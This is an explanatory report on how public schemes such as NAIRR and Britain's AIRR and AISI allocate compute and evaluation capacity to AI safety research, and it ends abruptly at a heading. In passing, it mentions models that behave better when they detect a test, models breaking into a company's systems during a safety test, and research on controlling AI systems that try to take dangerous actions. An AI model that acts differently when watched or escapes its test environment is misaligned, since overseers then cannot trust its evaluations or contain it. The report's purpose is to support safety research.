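# Public allocation of shared compute and evaluation capacity for AI safety research

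## What is being shared out and who needs it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can fail or do harm, and how to prevent this. Much of it needs costly hardware or access to models that their developers keep private, and researchers at universities, small non-profits and start-ups often have neither. Several governments now pay for some of this capacity and share it out among applicants. An allocating body is the public organisation that decides who may use the capacity, whether or not it owns the machines. It gives awards, each of which is a stated amount of capacity for one project over a stated period.

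Two of the main schemes are American. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a pilot offering researchers computing time, data and training, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making it permanent through a $35 million operations center, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. ACCESS, another NSF programme, allocates time on shared national computers and has served more than 2,000 institutions, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, smaller firms and public bodies free use of AI supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, according to *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the science department, DSIT. Nine countries and the European Union have public institutes that test AI systems and belong to a common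 network. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the rest.

### Compute and evaluation capacity

Compute means processing power, and in AI it mostly means time on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. Interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model gets from question to answer, is one kind of safety work that needs a lot of it. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model behaves better when it detects a test. She downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the billions of learned numbers that fix its behaviour). She runs several thousand prompts through it, some of which look like tests, and records the intermediate values at each layer. If some pattern in those values separates the two kinds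 of prompt, she suppresses the pattern, runs the prompts again and checks whether the answers get worse. She couldn't do this through a paid connection to a commercial chatbot, which returns text but not the intermediate values.

The size of the model determines how much hardware an experiment needs. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, and an A100, a common data-centre GPU, holds 80. A researcher therefore needs two A100s for the weights alone and more for the values she records. A model with 400 billion weights needs ten just to hold the weights. She needs all the chips at once, with fast links between them, so she could not run the experiment on ten chips lent one after another.

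Evaluation capacity includes people, test suites, secure environments, access to the model, and some compute. An evaluation might test, for example, whether a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, can break into well-defended software without help. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described such a test in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which the model has to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before the first run. The test also has to run in an environment the model cannot escape.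 The week before, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

Compute would hardly help this evaluator, because she cannot copy the model onto a public supercomputer and has to work through whatever connection the developer opens for her. A scheme that shares out compute therefore serves the first researcher well but does little for the evaluator, so the two goods need separate treatment.

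### The GPU hour

Allocating bodies usually count compute in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one chip in use for one hour. AIRR's entry-level award gives up to 10,000 of them, for use within three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* (UKRI, or UK Research and Innovation, is the national research funder). A year has 8,760 hours and a quarter of it 2,190, so:

10,000 GPU hours ÷ 2,190 hours ≈ 4.6 chips, running day and night for three months.

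The same sum gives the size of the pool. Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, has 5,448 chips, according to the government's guidance in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours a year.

This is a ceiling, since every machine loses time to repairs, failed jobs and idle gaps. The entry-level award is about 0.02% of that yearly maximum, which the whole machine would use up in under two hours. At the other end, a 2026 competition offered a single project up to 1.4 million GPU hours, according to the guidance for the *AI open access call*. That is enough to keep about 160 GPUs running for twelve months.

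The amount of training possible in 10,000 GPU hours depends on the chip. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed short stretches of training on various GPUs and extrapolated to full runs. For Pythia-1B, a small open model with a billion weights, their figures come to about 7,400 GPU hours on four RTX 3090s (a desktop card), 1,700 on four A100s and 770 on four H100s (a newer data-centre chip). They estimated that training the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model would take 32 days on eight H100s, or 6,144 GPU hours. Isambard-AI's chips are of the same generation as the H100, so an entry-level award would cover roughly one such run, with some hours left for mistakes.

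The unit also doesn't show how many chips are available at once. A hundred chips for 100 hours and five chips for 2,000 hours both come to 10,000 chip-hours, but only the first allocation has enough memory to hold a very large model.

### How short the supply is

The same paper is the source of the figures people still quote on academic compute. Over three weeks in April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues circulated a survey by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time. Some had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% could not spread a job over several machines in their institution's cluster. One reported waits of two to three days for a chip, and another said the waits grew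 much longer near deadlines. Analysing models, the category closest to interpretability, was one use of compute for 57% of respondents.

Fifty volunteers are a small sample, and people with a grievance about hardware were presumably more likely to answer. The respondents were also AI academics in general, not safety researchers specifically. Their access to hardware varied widely. One respondent's American college had four desktop cards in a single computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. Still, Allen and Taufer were repeating the figures of four GPUs and 85% in November 2026, which suggests that nobody has published a better count since. Four chips running for a week provide 672 GPU hours, so AIRR's entry-level award does not provide many more chips at once than this typical academic already had. However, the award lasts months instead of days, and it runs on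 chips of a generation that only 10% of the respondents could use.

Newer studies analyze published papers instead of surveying people. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) links greater GPU power to stronger models and a better chance of publication in top venues. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) finds that the GPU capacity reported in language processing papers rose between 2020 and 2025 and was higher in papers with industry authors. Even at the end of that period, only 49% of papers gave both the type and number of their GPUs, so the trend reflects only the papers that disclosed this information. The paper's title is also a reason not to treat compute as a measure of research quality.

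A survey of more than 400 AI researchers more directly challenges the idea that compute is what researchers lack. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that nobody had directly studied the researchers said to be short of compute. CSET's survey did so. Respondents said talent limited their choice of projects more than compute did, and they cited missing data more often than compute as a reason for dropping one. Academics and industry researchers reported similar levels of hardware use. The survey is older than the 2024 one but has a much larger sample, and it should lower anyone's confidence that free GPU hours would speed up every kind of safety research. The heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough, and that group includes researchers doing interpretability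 on large models but not those writing theoretical papers or studying small models.

Comparisons of supply also point to a gap, at least with industry. In 2024, CSET estimated that the NAIRR pilot's machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, while Meta alone planned to have 350,000 by the end of that year. Nearly 90% of the pilot's capacity was in one supercomputer, Summit, which its operators planned to retire that October.

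The British government's guidance refers to an "acute under-provision" of public compute for AI, but the evidence is more mixed. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which found that AIRR's capacity met user demand in its first phase. Both could be true, since demand for a new service comes only from people who know about it and qualify. The evaluation also found signs that capacity was starting to constrain demand as the government opened more access routes, notably one for start-ups.

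Salmon reports that a second consultancy, Technopolis, put current demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. Supplying 33 billion hours a year would take almost 700 Isambard-AIs at full use. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet around 15% of current British demand. If that share were measured in GPU hours, it would take about a hundred such machines, far more than Britain has, so the 15% probably counts something else, perhaps users. Neither estimate is a reliable basis for calculating how many GPU hours safety researchers lack.

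The only evidence on evaluation capacity is testimony, but the accounts agree. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several teams often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage cap, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) summarizes a United Nations scientific panel's finding that evaluation expertise and compute are concentrated in the places that build AI, which leaves other countries dependent on systems they cannot inspect.

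### Allocation, grant and licence

An allocation gives its holder hours on a particular machine, and unused hours lapse when the period ends. Unlike a grant, which can pay for whatever its budget allows, including salaries, an allocation comes with no money. According to the notice for AIRR's entry-level award, "No funding is provided". The allocating body can also interrupt access. For example, the terms of the *AI open access call* allow UKRI and the responsible department to pause a project's access to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs.

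The hours still have a money value in law, because free use of a public machine can count as a subsidy to a business. Under the same call, a small firm doing a feasibility study may receive compute worth at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If those costs are £100,000, the firm can receive £70,000 of compute and has to find the other £30,000 itself. Academic organisations are exempt from this rule. Cloud credits fall between machine hours and cash. The AIRR programme's *Cloud access call* offered smaller firms up to £400,000 per project, which they could spend only on computing from approved providers.

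Many researchers would rather have money than compute. Most respondents to the CSET survey chose grant funding as government help they would find useful, though many chose compute too. One argument for giving researchers compute time instead is that it can cost less. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that owning a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. A government that buys hardware and lends it out may get more research per dollar than one that pays researchers' cloud bills, provided it keeps the machines busy.

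A licence is a different thing again. It permits an act that the law otherwise forbids, so a broadcaster who transmits without a required licence commits an offence. A researcher whom AIRR turns down has lost a resource and nothing else. She may run the same experiment tomorrow on rented chips, if she can pay for them. This matters for how an allocating body should behave, because its proper question is how to divide something scarce, and not whether the research ought to happen. (An allocating body with open-ended discretion and no deadline can drift into answering the second question anyway.)

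The line is less clear for closed models. Nobody rents out an unreleased model, so an evaluator whom the developer refuses has no other way to get access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A developer's refusal is a private decision, but it affects the evaluator in much the same way as a state's refusal to grant a licence. A public body that shares out evaluation capacity can offer staff, test suites and secure rooms, but it cannot offer the model without an agreement with the developer.

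### Turnaround time

Turnaround time is the time from when a request is filed to when the applicant can first use a machine. It includes reviewing the request, matching the project to a machine and setting up accounts. If an allocating body takes two weeks to decide and six more to open an account, the turnaround time is eight weeks. It does not include the time each job then waits in the machine's queue.

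A wait of a few months does more harm in AI safety research than in most sciences, because developers replace their leading models within weeks or months. Allen and Taufer say the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months. Phillips cites the UN panel's finding that performance on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% to 88% in one year. Suppose a researcher applies for a three-month award on the day a model comes out, and the turnaround time is four months. Her results arrive seven months after the release. If compute keeps doubling at that rate, the newest models will by then have used about 2.6 times as much training compute as the newest models did when she applied, and the model she studied will probably have a successor.

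How much she loses depends on the work. If she is studying an open model, she keeps the weights, and a method that finds a pattern in one model may well find it in the next, though she would have to check. But if a developer gives testers ten days with a closed model before release, capacity that arrives in the third week cannot inform the decision about release, however large the award. Even testing that starts ten days before release may be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could already do harm during training or internal testing, and some evaluators want outside tests to begin then.

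## Where the capacity comes from

A public body can own machines, buy time on someone else's, or pass on time that companies give away. AI laboratories hold far more compute than any public scheme, and a share of it could be a fourth source. So far there have been only broken or vague promises and some recent proposals for this.

### Machines the public owns

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the clearest example of publicly funded capacity. Its first phase cost £300 million and produced Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The prime minister has since committed £1 billion to expand British compute twenty-fold within five years. The government runs the programme with UKRI, the two host universities and five hardware companies (AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia), according to the UK government's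 *AI Research Resource*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models safety researchers often want to study, are not among the partners.

Once a machine is running, operators can allocate time on it all year. Two of AIRR's access routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, have no closing date. UKRI opened Gateway to academic, commercial and individual researchers, and Rapid Access gives smaller firms up to 20,000 GPU hours to use within three months. Adding capacity is much slower, as the five-year target for the expansion suggests.

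The owner also sets the conditions. Under *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. For the largest awards, the government chooses the subject too. The 2026 competition described in the *AI open access call* offered up to 1.4 million GPU hours for "AI for Science" priorities such as nuclear fusion, materials science and medical research. A team studying deception in language models would have had to fit its work under the broadest heading, "AI-driven research and scientific discovery".

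Public ownership protects researchers from a supplier changing its mind, but the owner can still give other work priority. In its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, UKRI promises fellows advance notice and help with rescheduling when priority work displaces theirs. Publicly owned machines also age. The government's current list of AI Research Resource (AIRR) machines includes Zenith at Cambridge but no longer includes Dawn.

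The United States lost much more when Summit retired, since by CSET's figures the NAIRR pilot's other machines were equivalent to only about 600 H100s in total. Summit is not on the list for applicants in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The newest federally supported machines on that list have 1,360 H100-generation chips in total, under a third of what Summit alone had supplied. NAIRR users can get even less than that, because CSET found that many of the pilot's machines were already near capacity with other science.

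### Cloud time bought with public money

A government can give researchers credits to spend with commercial cloud providers instead of building a machine. Britain tried this in July 2026 with the *Cloud access call*, a pilot for about 20 projects worth up to £400,000 each, or £8 million in all. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU hour, one full award would buy 200,000 hours, twenty times AIRR's entry-level award. Twenty full awards would buy 4 million hours, about 8% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

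The call was open from 17 to 24 July, and winners were due to be set up in August. No government could build a supercomputer that fast. But firms had only a week to apply, and another round was not guaranteed.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade picks the projects, while the Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, distributes the credits and lends software engineers to teams that need them. Applicants had to be small or medium-sized UK businesses, so a safety start-up was eligible but a university laboratory was not. They could state a preferred cloud provider, but only winners would learn in detail which providers and services were available. Credits of this kind run out when a project has spent them or when the government stops paying, and unlike a supercomputer, they can't be reused by later applicants.

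### Capacity that companies donate

The NAIRR pilot relies on public machines and donated resources. NSF started it with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, who contribute computing time, models and software, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

By January 2026, some companies had paused their offers of donated compute. Dahan and colleagues listed three commercial cloud offers as open (IBM and its partners, Microsoft Azure and Voltage Park) and three as "On Pause": NVIDIA DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. Their slides don't explain why the offers were paused or give a date for their return. A researcher who had prepared her software for AWS would have had to wait or rebuild it for another provider. She would have had little ground for complaint, since a donor that has promised nothing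 beyond current awards is free to stop giving.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still offering access to their models, which helps researchers who test closed models more than a supercomputer could.

Donated capacity comes with conditions from both the programme and the donors. A NAIRR project must involve AI, take place at an eligible organisation in the United States, use its award within 12 months and make its results openly available. The programme's focus areas include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, so safety work fits more easily here than in Britain's science competition. Applicants may wait up to three months for a decision. Companies sit on the committee that matches approved projects to resources. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the non-government partners.

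NSF is now making part of this arrangement permanent. In September 2026 it gave $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. UC San Diego says the pilot had by then connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources. NSF says the centre will build a single national portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. The centre will also convene a forum whose members elect their own chair and board.

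NSF's $7 million a year pays for administration. The agency's terms rule out using the money to acquire or operate the hardware on which researchers run their projects, or to hold competitions that select and fund such hardware. The GPU hours still depend on federal machines with separate budgets and on what companies choose to donate. NSF will review the centre after 24 months and can renew it for another five years only if funds allow.

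Britain has a smaller donation specifically for safety. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At £2 per GPU hour, the full £5 million in credits would buy 2.5 million hours. Teams can use the grants to pay the people who run the experiments. The fund's backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, several charities and Anthropic, which develops the kind of model being studied.

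### Machines or vouchers

The first argument for owning machines is price. Eight chips running for five years provide 350,400 GPU hours. Divided over those hours, Khandelwal and colleagues' cost estimates for eight A100s come to about $0.57 per GPU hour to own and $1.86 to reserve from Amazon. The owner pays the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so owning is cheaper only if they are in use more than about 31% of the time.

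A national supercomputer costs more per chip than a single server. Isambard-AI would supply about 238 million GPU hours if it ran continuously for five years. Dividing the full £300 million by those hours gives £1.26 per GPU hour, or £2.52 if the chips are busy half the time. The comparison is rough because some of the £300 million went on Dawn, and Isambard-AI's chips are newer and faster than A100s. If the £300 million excludes electricity and staff, the real cost is higher. Owning probably still saves money on work that keeps the chips busy, but much less than Khandelwal and colleagues' threefold gap suggests.

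Vouchers are faster when a government needs capacity it doesn't have. If an important open model comes out in March and ministers want 20 teams working on it by May, they will have to rent. But vouchers can be slower for a single researcher. Someone with an idea in October can file a request with AIRR's Gateway that week, while the cloud call was open for one week in July. Her wait depends more on how the allocating body runs its process than on who owns the chips.

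Independence matters more for safety research than for most science because a safety researcher may be looking for faults in a company's product. She needs no company's permission to test an open-weight model on a public machine, but a voucher may put her work on servers owned by the model's developer or a competitor. The visible problem so far has been withdrawn access, as with the three paused clouds, rather than interference with findings. Purchased credits are safer than donated ones in this respect because a government can require continued access in the contract. For closed models, the source of compute hardly matters, since the researcher needs the developer's consent either way.

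Public machines look like the better purchase for steady work on open models. Vouchers can cover surges in demand and hardware that the public machines lack. Donations are welcome extra capacity, but an allocating body would be unwise to promise them to anyone for the period after the current award ends.

### A share of the laboratories' own compute

A small percentage of a large laboratory's compute would be more than most public schemes have. Five per cent of the H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would be 17,500 chips, more than three times as many as Isambard-AI has.

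The best-known pledge of this kind failed. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) recounts that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team responsible for this research, reported that OpenAI never delivered and that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though the team's total never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

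The pledge was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant, for example, 20% each year or 5% a year for four years, according to Quartz. On the second reading, the promise shrinks quickly beside a growing company. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 stock would be about 0.6% of what it had in the fourth year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20%, but to "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That phrase could cover much more than alignment research. (OpenAI's newer 20% figure, in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, is the extra compute it spends on watching its riskiest work. It provides no research time for anyone outside.)

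Laboratories can also change their voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, and now promises to pause only if it also has a substantial lead over rivals (Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). A laboratory could withdraw a compute pledge just as easily.

A legal minimum would be harder for companies to drop than a voluntary commitment. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that the US government require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on "transparent" safety research or donate it to outside safety non-profits. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it, and could later rise to about 25%. Companies would also have to use at least around 70% of their compute to serve customers. With the safety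 minimum at 25%, that would leave about 5% for capability research, which makes models more powerful, so the plan is mainly a way to slow that research.

The proposal relies on transparency for enforcement because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research inside a company. Companies would have to publish the results and, with approved exceptions, the code of everything they run on the reserved compute. A company that used the compute for capability research would bear the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies may keep their production code out of such experiments, which may make the research less relevant to the systems they use.

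The option to donate is the important part for researchers outside the laboratories, because without it the rule would increase safety research without giving them any compute time. The proposal does not specify how non-profits would divide donated compute, so an allocating body would still have to decide who receives it.

No such rule is in force. IFP, an American think tank, prefers a conditional version that would give companies incentives to move compute to customers or safety work only after automated AI research crossed a set risk threshold. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, reserves no compute for safety research, as Gan points out.

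### Who would give up the compute

A laboratory that must put more compute into safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to find out which source costs less. The model covers one laboratory during an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. At the start, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

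The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. One part of it builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, and another with every step to a higher level. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

hazard per month = (risk per month at this level + risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−knowledge)

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

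A regulator tries to minimize that probability within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

In the first case, all the added safety capacity comes from the customers' share. Safety's share can then rise from 5% to 14.8%, while the customers' share falls to 35.2% and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 57.7%. If the laboratory does more of the safety work early, the probability drops to 51%, because knowledge gained earlier reduces the risk for longer.

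Now suppose the regulator wants slightly more safety compute than that. Taking it from customers costs them services straight away but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level. It also keeps the laboratory at each level for longer, but in the main case the first effect is larger, and the same amount of compute removes 25% more hazard. The cost is that the takeoff ends later. Customers wait longer for better models, and also for the compute that capability research will no longer need. How much that second wait costs them depends on how much of the freed compute they could use:

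| Source of the extra safety compute | Hazard removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers could use all the freed compute | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers could use none of it | 0.111 |

The funding threshold is where the two sources cost the same. Gan assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of the compute behind them. If customers' share of compute rises from 35.2% to 95% when the takeoff ends, their services improve by 64%, since √(0.95 ÷ 0.352) ≈ 1.64. If it rises only to 45%, the improvement is 13%. The threshold is an improvement of about 34%, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5%. Customers are the cheaper source if their share rises above that level; otherwise capability research is cheaper.

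The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If extra services lose value faster than the square root implies, the threshold rises to 240%. No share can exceed 100%, so the compute should then come from capability research in every case. If they lose value more slowly, the threshold falls to 43%, and the compute should come from customers in both of the cases above. Gan describes this assumption as a choice rather than an estimate. The starting split also matters, because capability research is the better source whenever it uses more than 64% of compute. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that, on those accounts, the compute should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be under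 64%.

The probabilities depend entirely on the scenario. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain. It also gave 40% as the risk under careful regulation. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the model reproduced that figure. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore follows from those judgements and is not a forecast. With a starting risk of 25%, the same approach gives 14%, and the threshold stays at 63.5%. The model also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff. When Gan let the danger continue, a fixed split chosen under the same 11.5% limit left the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

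Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys and that the regulator can see what each chip is doing. The model treats safety research the same whether the laboratory or outsiders do it, so it can help decide who should pay for the compute but not who should receive it.

Gan's test of an uninformed regulator is more directly relevant to writing such a rule. The regulator had to fix the split before knowing how well safety research works. In most versions of the test, this added at most 0.15 percentage points of risk compared with an informed choice. When safety research also advanced capability, the added risk rose to as much as 5.9 points. The AI Futures Project expects most research in a laboratory to be a mixture of safety and capability work.

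## Deciding which work counts as safety research

A scheme that reserves capacity for safety research needs a test of which requests qualify. A strict test takes time and turns away some good work, while a loose one is quick but means that teams with ordinary AI projects can use up the reserve by describing their work as safety. A law requiring laboratories to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research would need such a test too.

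### Three definitions

NAIRR's first call, in 2024, was for projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". In its instructions to applicants, the NAIRR Pilot gave five examples of suitable aims: testing and verifying AI systems; improving accuracy and reliability "while controlling bias"; making models more interpretable and private; resisting adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail); and assuring that a model "aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees".

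Much ordinary machine learning qualifies under the words "accuracy" and "reliability". For example, a team that trains a better tumour detector and checks that it works equally well for men and women is improving accuracy while controlling bias. The listed aims also followed the phrase "including but not limited to", so a reviewer could not reject a project merely because its aim was not among them.

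By January 2026 NAIRR had six focus areas for research, according to slides by Dahan and colleagues, and none of them included the word "safety". The closest was "Advancing AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust." A method for detecting deception in a language model improves interpretability but may not enable scientific discovery, so a reviewer who reads the first "and" as requiring both would reject it. The same slides list benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable use, which suggests that reviewers need not require both.

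UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the scope of its Alignment Project by two questions. The first, which researchers call control, is how to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", even when the systems try to take them. The second, alignment, is how to "design AI systems which do not attempt to carry out such actions". AISI is open about method. It lists research problems under many disciplines and will also consider a project outside the list if it addresses either question.

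On a plain reading, four projects would fare like this:

| Project | NAIRR, 2024 | NAIRR, January 2026 | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a model behaves better when it detects a test | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Checking hiring software for bias | Yes | Probably, under "trust" | Probably not |
| Training a more accurate tumour detector and checking it for bias | Yes | Probably, as AI for science | No |
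| Using AI to propose new alloys | Second priority | Yes | No |

AISI's definition is the best of the three for a reserve, because applicants have to explain how their work would stop a dangerous action. It would be a poor definition for a scheme also meant to support research on bias or privacy, which many people would call safety research.

### How safety lost its priority at NAIRR

Safety was the theme of the whole 2024 call. Reviewers considered projects in healthcare, the environment and other fields only "secondarily", and fit with the theme was the first of six review criteria. The call set no quota of GPU hours for safety, but a safety project had a clear advantage over an equally good project in healthcare.

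NAIRR later replaced the theme with a list of 13 focus areas. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* reproduces the list (ALCF is a federal supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory), and the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* reproduces part of it. "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" was one area, alongside cancer treatment, advanced manufacturing and the resilience of farms and power grids. AI methods for scientific discovery had a separate entry. The January 2026 list puts interpretability, security and trust in the same entry as AI methods for scientific discovery.

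A safety project that reviewers think falls outside the six areas can still apply, but only as a second priority, the status healthcare had in 2024. The change in wording is not evidence of how many safety projects won awards before and after it. The change may be partly political, since by September 2025 the NAIRR Pilot (2025) described itself as continuing under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

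### Britain's reserve is for an institution

None of AIRR's public routes reserves a share of compute for safety research. UKRI lists resistance to attack and clear explanations of a model's decisions among many example topics for the Gateway route. But the assessor scores a project on its novel use of AI, its outputs and its support for the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policies. A study of deception in language models would have to earn its marks for supporting government policy.

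Safety research is harder to fit into the large awards. The *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU hours, about 17% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, and safety was not among its six priority areas. Safety was also not a priority area in the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), the first call in this series.

Start-ups have a slightly better opening, because "Trust & assurance" is one of six focus areas in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, which describes AIRR access for companies that the government's Sovereign AI Unit supports. But competition is heavy. The unit received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The hours requested are 1.4 times Isambard-AI's yearly maximum.

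The government guarantees compute to AISI itself. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the science department, DSIT, promised AISI a dedicated track on AIRR for evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysing risks from the most advanced systems. Slides from Isambard (2024) had already listed AISI among the bodies with a share of the machine. DSIT did not publish the size of the track. AISI decides how to use the track, so outside researchers benefit only if AISI chooses to share it.

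### Work that improves safety and capability together

Some research makes AI both safer and more powerful. One example is research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. If a team found a way to help people spot errors in a model's long mathematical proofs, a developer could use the method to catch a model that is hiding mistakes. The developer could also use it to make the model better at mathematics, by rewarding the model for proofs that pass.

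Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this overlap in the benchmarks that safety researchers use. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They defined a model's capability score as the single weighted combination of its test scores that varied most between models, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

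| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation (used to measure alignment) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias between groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text games | −49.9% |
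| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The first four benchmarks in the table therefore followed general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. A developer could have raised its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

These findings are a problem for any list of approved topics, because measures of the same topic can give very different results. Two machine ethics benchmarks, ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, gave opposite results. On the same set of questions, one measure of calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, and another had 95.5%.

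However, I would not use these correlations to reject applications, because they compare finished models and do not measure the effect of a research technique.

An oversight experiment on QuALITY might test whether a person with a weak assistant can catch a stronger model's errors, in which case the stronger model's own score would not matter. Ren and colleagues reply that existing oversight evaluations fail to separate safety from capability. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but it is weaker as a criticism of the research. They also warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures may no longer hold.

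An allocating body that excluded all work with a second benefit would lose much of the research on oversight and evaluation, but if it ignored second benefits, the tumour detector would qualify. A reasonable compromise is to ask each applicant how the project would improve safety beyond what a more capable model would bring anyway. Ren and colleagues similarly recommend that designers of new benchmarks report the correlation with capability. Neither NAIRR nor AISI includes such a requirement in its published review criteria.

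### Four ways to apply a definition

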